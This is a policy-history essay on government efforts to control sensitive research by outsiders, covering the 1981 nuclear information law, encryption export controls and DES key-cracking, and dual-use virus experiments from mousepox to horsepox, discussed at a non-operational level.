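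### The 1981 law on unclassified information

In December 1981 Congress gave the Energy Department power over some unclassified information by adding section 148 to the Atomic Energy Act. The department calls this information Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information. It covers three subjects within the government's military nuclear programmes: the design of nuclear plants, the security measures that protect plants and material, and the design, manufacture or use of weapons where officials have declassified the information.

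The department may restrict such information only if spreading it could reasonably be expected to cause significant harm by making it significantly more likely that someone will illegally produce a nuclear weapon, or steal or sabotage nuclear material or equipment. It must use the minimum restrictions necessary. Anyone who breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation. The department proposed detailed rules in 1983 and issued them in 1985, after universities and librarians objected that the draft was too broad.

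The clause on declassified weapon information addresses a problem that the Los Alamos affair had made prominent. In June 1980 Fygi told the House committee he doubted that officials could reclassify properly declassified information, since thousands of documents containing it might already have been released. Section 148 let them leave such information unclassified and still limit its circulation. The timing and subject suggest that the wrongly released papers influenced this clause. The rest of the section deals more with theft and sabotage, and Congress had already given the NRC similar power over security plans at private plants in 1980.

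The 1981 law would not have stopped Morland, because the department's rules apply to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and he had written his article himself. Congress left the words "all data" in the definition of Restricted Data, so the doctrine the government had used against him remained in force.

### Whether Morland should have published

Morland argued that citizens could not debate nuclear weapons properly while officials could end any argument by invoking secrecy. Warren saw no plausible reason the public needed technical details for that debate, and many of Morland's allies in the movement against nuclear weapons agreed with Warren. FAS urged the magazine to consider the damage the article could do to nonproliferation efforts and to the law on press freedom. Even the Argonne physicists had thought Morland could attack secrecy with far less specific remarks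 about the bomb.

Day answered that the mystique of the hydrogen bomb did not deter governments with the means to build one, and that its real function was to keep the American public out of the discussion. If he was right, a general description of the weapon would have left the mystique intact, and only a specific account could have dispelled it.

The public's reaction does not support Morland. When he explained the secret at a press conference, the journalists listened with what he called "polite uninterest". A former official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued that the article had not increased public scrutiny of nuclear weapons or pressure for arms control. The lawsuit started a serious public argument, but mostly about censorship.

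The objection that publication would aid proliferation has also gained little support. Wellerstein found that no country without hydrogen bombs when the article appeared developed them during the rest of the Cold War, except possibly Israel. India claimed to have tested one in 1998, and North Korea made the same claim in 2017. No evidence has emerged that Morland's article helped either country, and similar descriptions had been in print for many years by then.

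This is only moderately reassuring, because weapons programmes do not disclose their sources and few countries could have used the article. To build a hydrogen bomb, a government first needs a working fission bomb, experienced designers and a large industry. Those requirements explain why the article did so little harm, and they would have been the same if Warren's injunction had lasted.

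## Outside cryptographers and the loosening of encryption controls, 1977–2000

Anyone with a computer can use a published encryption method, whereas a reader of Morland's article would have needed a large industry to act on it. When academic cryptographers began publishing strong methods in the 1970s, American officials had no material like plutonium that they could control instead. They tried to control the research papers for a few years before giving up. They controlled encryption products sold abroad for much longer, but had relaxed most of those controls by 2000.

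Outsiders showed in the 1970s that they could invent strong encryption without access to classified information, and in the 1990s that they could break the weak encryption the government let companies export.

### Key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a computer, the key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and its length is the number of bits. An eavesdropper who knows the method but lacks the key can try every possible key until the message makes sense, which cryptographers call a brute-force attack. Each extra bit can be 0 or 1, so it doubles the number of keys to try.

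A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, or about 72 quadrillion. A computer testing a million keys a second would take about 13 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key. On average, it would find the right key in half that time.

A longer key adds very little work for the user, but a key of any fixed length becomes easier to break as computers get faster. Whenever computers double in speed, an attacker can search for a key one bit longer in the same time.

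### A short key and a warning letter

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an encryption method with a 56-bit key designed by IBM, to protect its unclassified data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had helped evaluate it. According to NSA's own declassified history, the agency wanted a standard that would resist everything except a massive brute-force attack. NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

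Academic cryptographers thought the key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) was too short. At a government workshop in 1976, officials replied that a brute-force attack would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought a special machine could be built for $10 million to $12 million and would take between six months and ten years to try every key, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). The committee reported that most scientists considered DES more than adequate for five to ten years. Both sides knew brute force would eventually work but disagreed about when it would become cheap.

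In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical system, called RSA after their initials. Cryptologists working in secret had discovered the RSA technique five years earlier, and the NSA still regarded it as classified. The agency had reviewed Rivest's application for government funding but missed its importance. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports in Stanford's alumni magazine that RSA's inventors offered a copy of their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests.

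In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium that included Hellman's work. He warned that publishing papers on encryption might break arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists soon discovered that he worked for the NSA.

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, who concluded that publication was legal. The lawyer said the university would defend him in court, but he would have to serve any jail sentence himself. Two of Hellman's students had planned to present their own papers, but after talking to their families they stood beside him on stage while he presented the papers for them. The government took no action.

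The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The agency's history gives the same account but adds that he had already been promoting the idea internally. His letter brought the papers far more attention than they would otherwise have had, because reporters took an NSA employee's objection as a sign that the research mattered.

### From a draft law to voluntary review

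Vice Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA that same month. His senior staff told him he could do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers and companies to cooperate voluntarily. Those who favoured doing nothing argued much as Norris Bradbury had about the Pennsylvania manuscript. They feared that any public discussion would lead other countries to notice their weak codes and buy better equipment.

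Inman first sought a law, and his lawyers drafted a bill that would have let a new board restrict sensitive cryptologic information for up to five years, with prison for violators. The Atomic Energy Act already gave officials a comparable power over private work on nuclear weapons. But Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over commerce and research, and the bill did not become law.

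Patent law already let the government order private inventors to keep their inventions secret. In 1978 it ordered George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. The government withdrew the order after protests, and Inman later called it a bureaucratic error because the material was already public. He had himself approved a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, his reviewers had disagreed about the scrambler, and he thought the agency should err on the side of national security in doubtful cases. The government lifted that order too.

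In 1980, at the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the agency's general counsel. The next year the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to comply. Hellman voted for the plan. Davida, the only member to oppose it, feared it would be a first step towards compulsion.

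Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme, objected to two and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found that the NSA had asked for only a few changes since then and that the scheme had apparently not discouraged research in the long term. The agency even helped Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, get a secrecy order on a patent application lifted.

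This record is good evidence that the review did little harm, but much weaker evidence that it protected anything, because authors could publish whatever they liked. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published anyway. Sources disagree about how long the scheme lasted. The National Research Council considered it still in effect in 1996, whereas Inman recalled that it fell apart after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied. Both may be right if the procedure formally remained in place after most authors had stopped using it.

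Such an arrangement was also unusually easy in cryptography. Wallerstein noted that the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency knew the subject thoroughly and had concerns about few papers.

The NSA could also influence research by paying for it. In 1980 it offered to fund a proposal that Adleman had sent to the National Science Foundation. Adleman refused because he worried about what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his results, and the foundation funded him instead.

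### Breaking the exportable keys

American law treated encryption as a munition, and well into the 1990s companies generally needed the State Department's permission to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. Outsiders began to show publicly how weak 40-bit keys were. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, spent eight days using idle computers to find the 40-bit key to a test transaction encrypted by Netscape's web browser. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

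DES keys took longer, but in early 1998 tens of thousands of computers cooperating over the internet found one in 39 days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group in San Francisco, then built a machine to find DES keys by connecting an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips. EFF reported that the machine took less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000. On 15 July 1998, after testing more than 88 billion keys a second for 56 hours, it won a contest run by RSA Laboratories by decoding the message "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys".

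At that speed the machine would need about nine and a half days to try every 56-bit key, so it had found the right one after trying a quarter of them. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) gave the average search time as 4.5 days. The machine could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. If IBM had accepted the 48-bit key that the NSA wanted, trying every key would have taken less than an hour.

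Over three years, such a machine could find about 230 keys at roughly $1,100 each, ignoring electricity and staff. Few people would spend that much to read a stranger's letter, but a thief might spend it to decrypt a bank transfer.

Diffie pointed out that an attacker could not hide a vast internet collaboration, and so could not use one against real secrets, but could run a private machine unnoticed. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier said experts had known for years that such a machine was possible. He thought the news was that it was cheap, which the Justice Department and the FBI had been denying.

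It is less clear how much the machine surprised officials. EFF built it to rebut government claims that reading one DES message would take multimillion-dollar computer networks months. But the NSA had deliberately left brute force as the way to break DES, and Inman later said the aim had been to protect companies and individuals against everyone except a determined foreign state, so the agency probably learned little about the method. But the machine showed that a small charity could now do what the standard's designers had expected only a government to afford.

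EFF published the complete design in a book, on paper only, because putting it on the internet might have broken the export rules. John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student, had kept his bomb design to himself. EFF argued that other researchers needed the details to check and improve on its work. Unlike Phillips, it could also point to a remedy, which was to use longer keys. The same machine would need more than a hundred billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. But replacing DES took time and money, and publication put people who had not yet done so at risk. When the NSA proposed a stronger method in 1987, the banks asked it to wait because they had invested so much in DES.

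### The case for controls

One reason officials wanted limits was foreign intelligence. In January 1979, in the first public speech by a director of the NSA, Inman argued that unrestricted publication would help foreign targets improve their codes and might help others defeat American ones. Like Theodore Taylor on bomb design, he said he could not give details without exposing secrets, so his audience had to take his word.

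The police had a narrower problem, which was that a court-authorised wiretap is nearly worthless if encryption leaves officers recording only noise. The government preferred to solve this with key recovery, in which somebody keeps a spare key that police can obtain with legal authority. In 1993, after AT&T announced an encrypted telephone, the White House proposed a chip called Clipper that would work this way. Nearly every written comment opposed it, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in 1994.

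The police argument could hold even if some criminals used strong encryption. Many criminals would use whatever came with their telephone or computer, so a way into popular products could preserve much of what wiretaps provided. Later experience gives this some support. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that there had long been almost no demand for strong systems outside governments, and that less foreign traffic ended up encrypted than he had feared. Hellman added that people who do use good encryption often make mistakes that leave their messages readable.

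But the same popular products protected everyone else. In September 1998 Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told reporters that 95 percent of his department's communications travelled over public networks. He wanted strong encryption to protect them, but he also wanted to be able to pursue terrorists and hostile states that used it.

### Why the rules eased

The government began to replace DES before EFF built its machine. In 1993 its standards institute said it might propose a stronger method at the next review, due in 1998. In January 1997, before anyone outside government had publicly broken a DES key, it opened a public contest to find a replacement. The academics' long campaign against the 56-bit key may have influenced the decision, but the standard's age alone would have justified it.

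A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (1996) let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. On 16 September 1998, two months after EFF's success, the administration made that permission permanent and dropped the key-recovery condition. It also allowed exports with keys of any length to American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and to banks, insurers, hospitals and online merchants in about 45 countries.

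The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) attributed the changes to several months of talks with industry, law enforcement and privacy groups, and did not mention EFF's code-breaking machine. The talks had intensified in March at Vice President Al Gore's request. The list of favoured customers also seems to have come from bargaining with business. EFF's influence is hard to see, because the policy freed 56-bit products for export worldwide just after EFF had shown that they were insecure.

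That compromise lasted little more than a year. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued in January, let companies sell encryption of any key length to private customers almost anywhere, usually after a single technical review. Companies still needed a licence to sell most products to foreign governments, and the embargo on seven countries accused of supporting terrorism remained. The renamed Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) later gave mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits the simpler treatment that weaker ones already received.

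Foreign competition was a strong reason for the change. A count in December 1997 found DES in 281 foreign products, so the controls were keeping American companies out of a market without keeping DES from foreign users. When the government issued the January 2000 rule, it also cited companies' fears that the European Union would lift controls on encryption trade among its members, and promised that American exporters would not lose out.

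The courts also put pressure on the rules for publishing encryption code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a licence was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court agreed that September to rehear the case, so the ruling was not final, and a judge in Ohio had sided with the government in a similar dispute in 1998. The January 2000 rule let people post open source code online if they sent the government a copy or its web address, which met much of Bernstein's complaint. The lawsuit probably contributed to the change, though the bureau attributed it partly to the growth of open-source software.

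Business pressure and foreign products could probably have produced the new rules without EFF's machine. Its most plausible effect was to make a 56-bit limit harder to defend as a compromise. This may help explain why the 1998 limits were abandoned so quickly, though no official statement credits the machine. The cryptographers of the 1970s had a larger influence. Their published methods made commercial encryption possible on a scale the NSA had not planned for, and by the 1990s the companies that sold it had become the strongest opponents of the controls.

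The administration continued to support police access. In 1998 it backed an FBI technical centre to help officers deal with encrypted evidence, and the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) accompanied a bill to give investigators more legal tools, staff and equipment. Inman's priorities also changed eventually. After the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter, he said that if he faced the choice again he would ask how quickly strong encryption could reach the companies that needed it.

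## Virus experiments and the rules on research and DNA orders, 2001–2018

The Electronic Frontier Foundation could publish the design of its code-breaking machine partly because longer keys would defeat it. Biologists who published alarming results about viruses had no such remedy, since developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes far longer than changing a key. Their work also made it harder to separate information from material. A bomb design is useless without fissile material, but a virus is little more than genetic instructions in a protein coat, and by the early 2000s companies sold made-to-order DNA, the chemical that carries such instructions in most living things.

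Five teams of scientists and one newspaper tested official assumptions about this between 2001 and 2018. The newspaper's reporter was a complete outsider. The scientists had well-equipped laboratories and years of training, and most had public money. They were outsiders only in that they had no access to weapons secrets and worked outside the agencies responsible for security. Their results are good evidence of what skilled professionals could do with open knowledge, but much weaker evidence of what amateurs could do.

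### Mousepox and the anthrax letters

In early 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed mice, including animals that vaccination or inherited resistance should have protected. They had been trying to make a virus that would sterilise mice, whose plagues damage Australian crops. Jackson worked for the government, at Australia's national science agency, but his field was pest control.

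Mousepox does not infect people, and officials had no reason to treat it as a security problem. American rules at the time regulated shipments of a short list of dangerous organisms, on the assumption that the danger lay in the organisms themselves. But mousepox is related to smallpox, and according to *Dual-use decision making*, people feared somebody might use the research to alter a virus that spreads among humans. The team consulted Australian officials, then published the paper in full.

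In autumn 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American senators and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring laboratories that held listed pathogens to register and their staff to undergo background checks. The Federal Bureau of Investigation later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the Bureau was right, the attack showed the danger from insiders, but it also made people more nervous about what outsiders were publishing. According to *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*, the mousepox paper was one of two that raised serious concern among scientists and officials after the attack. The paper had appeared months before the letters, so the attack probably did as much as the finding to make it a policy issue.

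### Poliovirus and the Fink report

In July 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that it had made infectious poliovirus from the virus's published genetic sequence, without a natural sample. The Defense Department had paid for the work. The World Health Organization (WHO) was trying to eradicate polio and had expected the disease to be gone for good once the virus had disappeared from nature and laboratories had destroyed or locked up their samples. Wimmer's result meant that somebody could bring the virus back, which weakened the case for ever stopping vaccination.

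The journal *Science* published the paper in full. Wimmer presented the work as a warning, and Congressman Dave Weldon introduced a resolution criticising the journal for printing it. Many virologists were unimpressed because poliovirus has one of the smaller viral genomes, about 7,500 chemical letters long, and they had long assumed it could be synthesised. In 2003, while the government was considering new requirements, many journal editors agreed to screen manuscripts for weapons potential themselves.

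Meanwhile, the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, had appointed a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Dual dual-use research of concern* attributes the committee's creation to the recognition that no national or international body had authority to weigh the risks of such research. The committee's report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, introduced the term "dual use dilemma" for beneficial research that somebody could misuse to cause harm (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015, *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*).

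The Fink report discussed both the mousepox and the poliovirus experiments, so their influence on it is documented. The report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out or published them, including any that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. It relied mainly on scientists to police themselves, with a national board to advise them.

The government created that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), in 2004. Its members were scientists, lawyers, and experts in security and public health, and they could only advise. In 2005 they reviewed two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and recommended open publication. In 2007 the board proposed a system for overseeing what it called "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results somebody could directly misapply to threaten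 public health, agriculture or the environment. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal still had no official response in late 2011.

### The Guardian's order

On 14 June 2006 the British newspaper *The Guardian* reported that it had bought a fragment of smallpox DNA by mail order. Its reporter, James Randerson, had a company in Gateshead make the fragment and deliver it to a home in London. The newspaper had asked for three small changes that made the fragment harmless, according to the Agence France-Presse account in Trend's *Deadly viruses can be assembled with purchases over the Internet* (2006). Morton explains in *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* (2006) that the company didn't know what it had made because it did not check its orders against the genomes of dangerous organisms.

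Smallpox no longer exists in nature, and governments relied on securing the known stocks in the United States and Russia, which did nothing to control orders for its DNA. The Register's *UK paper buys smallpox online* (2006) pointed out that the fragment had 78 letters and the smallpox genome has 185,000, so the newspaper had bought about 0.04 percent of it. *The Guardian* conceded that building the virus was beyond a "kitchen chemist" and would take money, a laboratory and people with doctorates. Its order usefully showed that one company did not check, but not that anyone could turn many such orders into a virus.

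In *Comments on Mail Ordering Smallpox Genes* (2006), the biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson objected to the newspaper's demand for regulation. He argued that the threat was not imminent, and that rules would make it harder for the authorities to learn who was using the technology and to respond if a threat arose. This argument has some force against a ban or heavy licensing, but less against asking companies to check their orders, which would give the authorities more information about customers.

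Some companies were already checking their orders. In late 2005 the magazine *New Scientist* investigated the trade in an article that Bioethics Today reposted as *The Bioweapon is In the Mail*. The manager of one Texas company told the magazine that he had refused an order after learning that the customer, who worked at an American biotechnology firm, was buying the gene for a friend abroad. The article also reported that NSABB was considering the issue and that researchers at MIT and two other institutions had begun studying it. American officials were therefore working on the problem some months before Randerson placed his order.

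The remedy was synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA check the customer and the sequence ordered. Several of the largest firms adopted a common standard in 2009, and the Department of Health and Human Services issued national guidance in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary, and the government did not try to make screening a condition of its research funding until after 2022. *The Guardian*'s story is the most memorable example of the problem, but a British newspaper story can't have done much to cause an American policy that appeared four years later and that experts had been preparing before the story ran.

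### The bird flu experiments

By early 2012 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had infected about 600 people, nearly all of them through contact with poultry, and had killed almost 60 percent of them. It did not pass easily from person to person. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paid two virologists to investigate whether it could start to do so. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as substitutes for people.

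Neither man was an outsider in the way that the Pennsylvania physicists were. The government had supported the project from the start, inspectors had approved both laboratories, and Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. But the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) found that NIH did not know the results could be misused until the researchers submitted their papers. Officials had assumed that checking a laboratory's safety was the same as checking the project, and nobody had been responsible for asking how others might use the results.

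Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, where he reportedly said that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid". He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*.

### The attempt to publish in part

The government asked NSABB to review both papers that autumn. Its acting chairman, the geneticist Paul Keim, later told the Senate that the members were unanimous against full publication and then split over whether to allow even a shortened version (Keim 2012, *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*). The majority recommended that the journals print the conclusions and leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work. On 20 December NIH (2011) announced this non-binding advice and promised that the government would find a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

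The editors were willing to try this form of tiered access. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) reports that they would consider removing details from the papers only if flu researchers and the people who track outbreaks could get the full results. The plan therefore depended on someone keeping a list of approved readers.

Livermore had no such difficulty with the Nth Country Experiment, because everyone it briefed already held a clearance. The people who most needed the flu results included health officials in countries where H5N1 was infecting people, and the American clearance system was not set up to share results with them. American policy was also that the results of basic research should be either open or classified, with nothing in between. If the government required a security review before publication, the research could lose its exemption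 from export controls, and a scientist might then need a licence to send the details to a foreign colleague.

Withholding the results also posed a diplomatic problem. Under an international agreement, countries that send flu samples abroad are supposed to share in the benefits of research on them. The Congressional Research Service reported that some of those countries might regard the withholding as a breach and send fewer samples, which would make it harder to spot a pandemic early.

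Three months after NIH's promise, officials told NSABB that they were still looking for a way to pass on the details. The geneticist Ken Berns, an NSABB member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international system for doing this and that "no agency was willing to take it on". In 2012 the Royal Society in London, the WHO and several governments were discussing the papers, but none volunteered for the job, which would have meant deciding whose scientists to trust and taking the blame for any leak.

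### The reversal

The WHO convened 22 experts in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier and Kawaoka were among the 22, according to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) by CIDRAP News, which is run by an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. NIH then asked both men for revised papers, and NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some corrections.

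NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. They thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near term, that the results could improve monitoring of wild viruses, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. They also had a clearer account of the experiments. Much of the public alarm had come from a belief that the airborne virus killed the ferrets that caught it, and the researchers explained that it did not.

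This did not reassure everyone. Thomas Inglesby, a physician who directed the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's biosecurity centre, pointed out to the Senate that Fouchier's virus killed ferrets when researchers put it directly into their windpipes, as natural H5N1 did. He had seen no evidence that the altered virus would be milder in people. The six dissenters considered Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that its benefits would arrive soon, since few countries could read the genes of wild viruses quickly enough to act on them. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because his team had worked with a milder strain.

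The vote also followed a secret briefing. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), Keim said that intelligence officials had left many members with the impression that full publication would hardly increase the risk of misuse, while refusing to publish would harm some fragile international agreements. The members could not examine the evidence, which was classified at a higher level than the briefing, and Keim admitted that they pretty much had to take it on faith. He thought the briefing had a great effect on the outcome.

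Michael Osterholm, one of the members, complained to NIH that the meeting had been meant more to find a way out of a difficult situation than to weigh risks and benefits. Keim conceded that the speaker list was biased, because the main speakers were the two authors and a third scientist who had worked with them. But he argued that the members were used to questioning other scientists' work and had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded the research, rejected many of Osterholm's criticisms.

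The board never ranked its reasons, so nobody can be sure which was decisive. But its options had narrowed since November, when members could choose to publish part of each paper and share the rest privately. By March there was no way to share the details privately, so the only real choices were to publish them for everyone or withhold them even from the people who were supposed to use them. All the members, including those who voted to publish, still wanted the government to build a system of controlled access for future cases.

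Francis Collins, the director of NIH, accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The editors of *Nature*, who had commissioned their own assessment of the risks, announced that they would no longer consider removing key details from papers or limiting who could read them, which made another such attempt less likely. No misuse of either paper has come to light.

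### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials had no law for blocking a scientific paper, so they used the European Union's export controls on technology with military uses. Sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, counted as an export. Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence, although according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) he risked up to six years in prison. He then applied and got one, and the Erasmus Medical Center sued to establish that he should not have needed it.

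The European rules exempt "fundamental" research, done to understand nature rather than for a practical purpose. Fouchier claimed the exemption, but he had defended the experiments elsewhere as a way to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in research ethics who discussed the case with Arms Control Law, thought this "not so coherent". Any scientist in Fouchier's field faced the same difficulty, because practical benefits helped justify the risk of the work but weakened the case for exempting it from the licence.

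On 20 September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government, citing the need to prevent the spread of weapons. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies would also need a permit. On 15 July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling, but only because Fouchier had received his licence and so had no grounds for complaint. The Dutch courts, like the American courts in the cases of *The Progressive* and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, never finally decided whether a government may require researchers to get permission to publish their own work.

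Van der Bruggen believed that the old rule still applied in practice, and that a scientist who objected would have to go to court before asking for a licence. A paper in a Dutch journal would not formally be an export, though foreigners could read it online within minutes. Fouchier had already announced his main result in Malta without a licence. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed an independent commission that could advise scientists while a project was under way. In October 2014 the government declined, saying that its own export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

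### Controls on funding, 2012–2017

After 2012, most American policy shifted from controlling publication to deciding which experiments to fund. A funding agency can stop a project before it produces results that would need to be kept secret, and it doesn't need an editor's cooperation. The students who designed bombs had needed no grants, but virologists need expensive laboratories, and many depend on government money.

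On 29 March 2012, the day NSABB reconvened, the government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the policy revived the system NSABB had proposed in 2007. Agencies had to review any project they funded that involved one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an organism more transmissible. NIH checked 381 outside projects and found ten of concern, seven of them on influenza. It found none among 404 projects in its own laboratories.

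Fauci told the Senate that the attention to H5N1 had prompted "a fresh look" at such research, and that the policy was a result. The ideas behind it were older than the controversy but had not been adopted for almost five years, so this is one of the clearer cases of a demonstration speeding up a rule.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, also agreed to a 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible among mammals. The pause lasted a year. In February 2013, the month after it ended, the Department of Health and Human Services set conditions for funding such work. The most important condition was that the virus could also evolve naturally. Otherwise, a laboratory would be creating a new danger in order to study it.

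Accidents at government laboratories prompted the next change. In 2014 the laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax samples by mistake, contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus that should have been destroyed or moved decades earlier. Epstein stresses that none of these incidents involved an engineered pandemic virus. Even so, they led the White House on 17 October 2014 to pause funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause targeted those experiments because of the H5N1 dispute.

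By then the argument had shifted from whether terrorists might copy an experiment from a paper to whether a virus might escape. Before the pause, scientists in the Cambridge Working Group had urged that such work be curtailed until someone had measured its risks and benefits. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined a rival group, Scientists for Science, which replied that researchers could do the work safely and that nobody could accurately predict the benefits of research. A commissioned study of the risks and benefits, delivered in 2016, showed that both sides were partly right. It helped officials decide which experiments to worry about, but it could not quantify the value of knowledge that did not yet exist.

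The White House published guidance for a permanent system in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own framework that December, ending its part of the pause. A panel above the funding agency would review any project reasonably expected to create a virus that was probably both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Earlier rules had started from a list of organisms, which the 2001 mousepox experiment had shown was not enough. The new framework considered what an experiment might produce.

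Some researchers objected that they could not know in advance what an experiment would produce, and Fouchier's group was apparently surprised by its own success. Epstein answers that any rule for preventing risky experiments must rely on forecasts, because waiting for the result defeats the purpose. The bigger problem was that the framework was rarely used. It had led to reviews of only four projects by 2024, although 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did work that might create such viruses. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the system was missing most of the research it was meant to cover.

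### Horsepox

The framework covered only work that the American government paid for, and the next controversy fell outside it. On 19 January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta, in Canada, and Seth Lederman of Tonix Pharmaceuticals, the American company that funded the work. They had recreated horsepox, a virus that scientists considered extinct, from the genetic sequence of a sample taken from a Mongolian horse in 1976. Tonix wanted to turn it into a safer smallpox vaccine.

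Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but it belongs to the same family as smallpox and has a genome of similar length. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, acknowledged that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used to assemble smallpox. They argued that the policy of locking up the last smallpox stocks had been in trouble since Wimmer's team rebuilt poliovirus, and that their own paper showed that the technology could probably be used to assemble any virus.

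Inglesby, who by then led the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, replied in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) that publishing the process lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox and that the expected benefits did not justify this. The policy scholar Gregory Koblentz, in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (2018), found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker still. If he was right, the public had taken on a risk for very little benefit. Volker Thiel, the virologist who had edited the horsepox paper for *PLOS ONE*, accepted that the worry was valid but saw "no major change" in the likelihood of smallpox's return.

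The authors and their critics could both be right, because something can be possible in principle and still become easier in practice. The smallpox genome is about 25 times as long as that of poliovirus, so experts in 2017 could reasonably believe that somebody would synthesize it one day without knowing how soon. The horsepox paper showed them, and everybody else, how close that day was. This left the authors in some difficulty, because a result that only confirmed what everyone knew was not much of a warning, while a real advance would support Inglesby's point about the hurdles.

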